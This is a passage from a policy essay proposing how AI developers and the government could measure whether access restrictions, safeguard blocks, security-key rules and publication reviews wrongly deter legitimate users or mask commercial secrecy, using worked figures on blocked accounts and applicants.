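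DeepMind could separate safety reasons from commercial ones by having safety reviewers record their decision on a paper before anyone considers its commercial effects. If the reviewers clear the paper and the company still refuses to publish it, the refusal counts as secrecy. The White House could likewise record its security decision on an access request before considering computing capacity, so that a company turned away for lack of capacity wouldn't look like a security risk.

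### What each gate would need to count

Developers with access programmes could measure deterrence unusually well, because their records already cover part of the eligible pool. They can see which users blocked by a safeguard later apply. Suppose a safeguard blocks 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them apply and the developer approves 800, an approval rate of 80%. Independent reviewers then look at how 200 of the 9,000 non-applicants had used the model, and judge that 50 were doing honest security work. That suggests about 2,250 of the non-applicants were defenders, with a range of roughly 1,700 to 2,800. Even if the developer judged all 1,000 applications correctly, it would be reaching only about a quarter of the defenders it had blocked.

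To measure deterrence, Anthropic and OpenAI would need to publish the number of blocked accounts, how many of those accounts opened and finished an application, and the reviewers' estimate for the rest, along with the figures that any strict board should publish. To measure screening, they would also need to report how many approved users later lost access for misuse and how many refused applicants succeeded on a second attempt. These counts would still miss people who heard about the restrictions and never tried the model.

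OpenAI could also measure whether a security requirement drives away legitimate users. It gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to register a physical security key or lose access. These users had already passed its review, so OpenAI could count how many left and check whether their earlier work had been legitimate. Giving free keys to a random half of new applicants would show how much of the loss came from the cost and trouble of getting a key.

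The government would have to publish how many organisations asked to join the trusted-partner list or were proposed by a developer, how many it refused, and whether each refusal concerned risk, capacity or nationality. It could do so without naming anyone. A survey of infrastructure operators could then identify those that wanted access but didn't know how to ask for it.

DeepMind would need to count papers at each stage, from the first internal request to publication, and record the waiting time and the reason for every refusal. For refused papers, it could check whether rivals later published the same results and whether those publications caused any harm. It would also have to ask current and former researchers which finished results they never wrote up, and why, to find the papers that nobody submitted. Comparing generative AI with fields outside the embargo, before and after the rules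 changed, would help separate the effect of the rules from a general move towards products.
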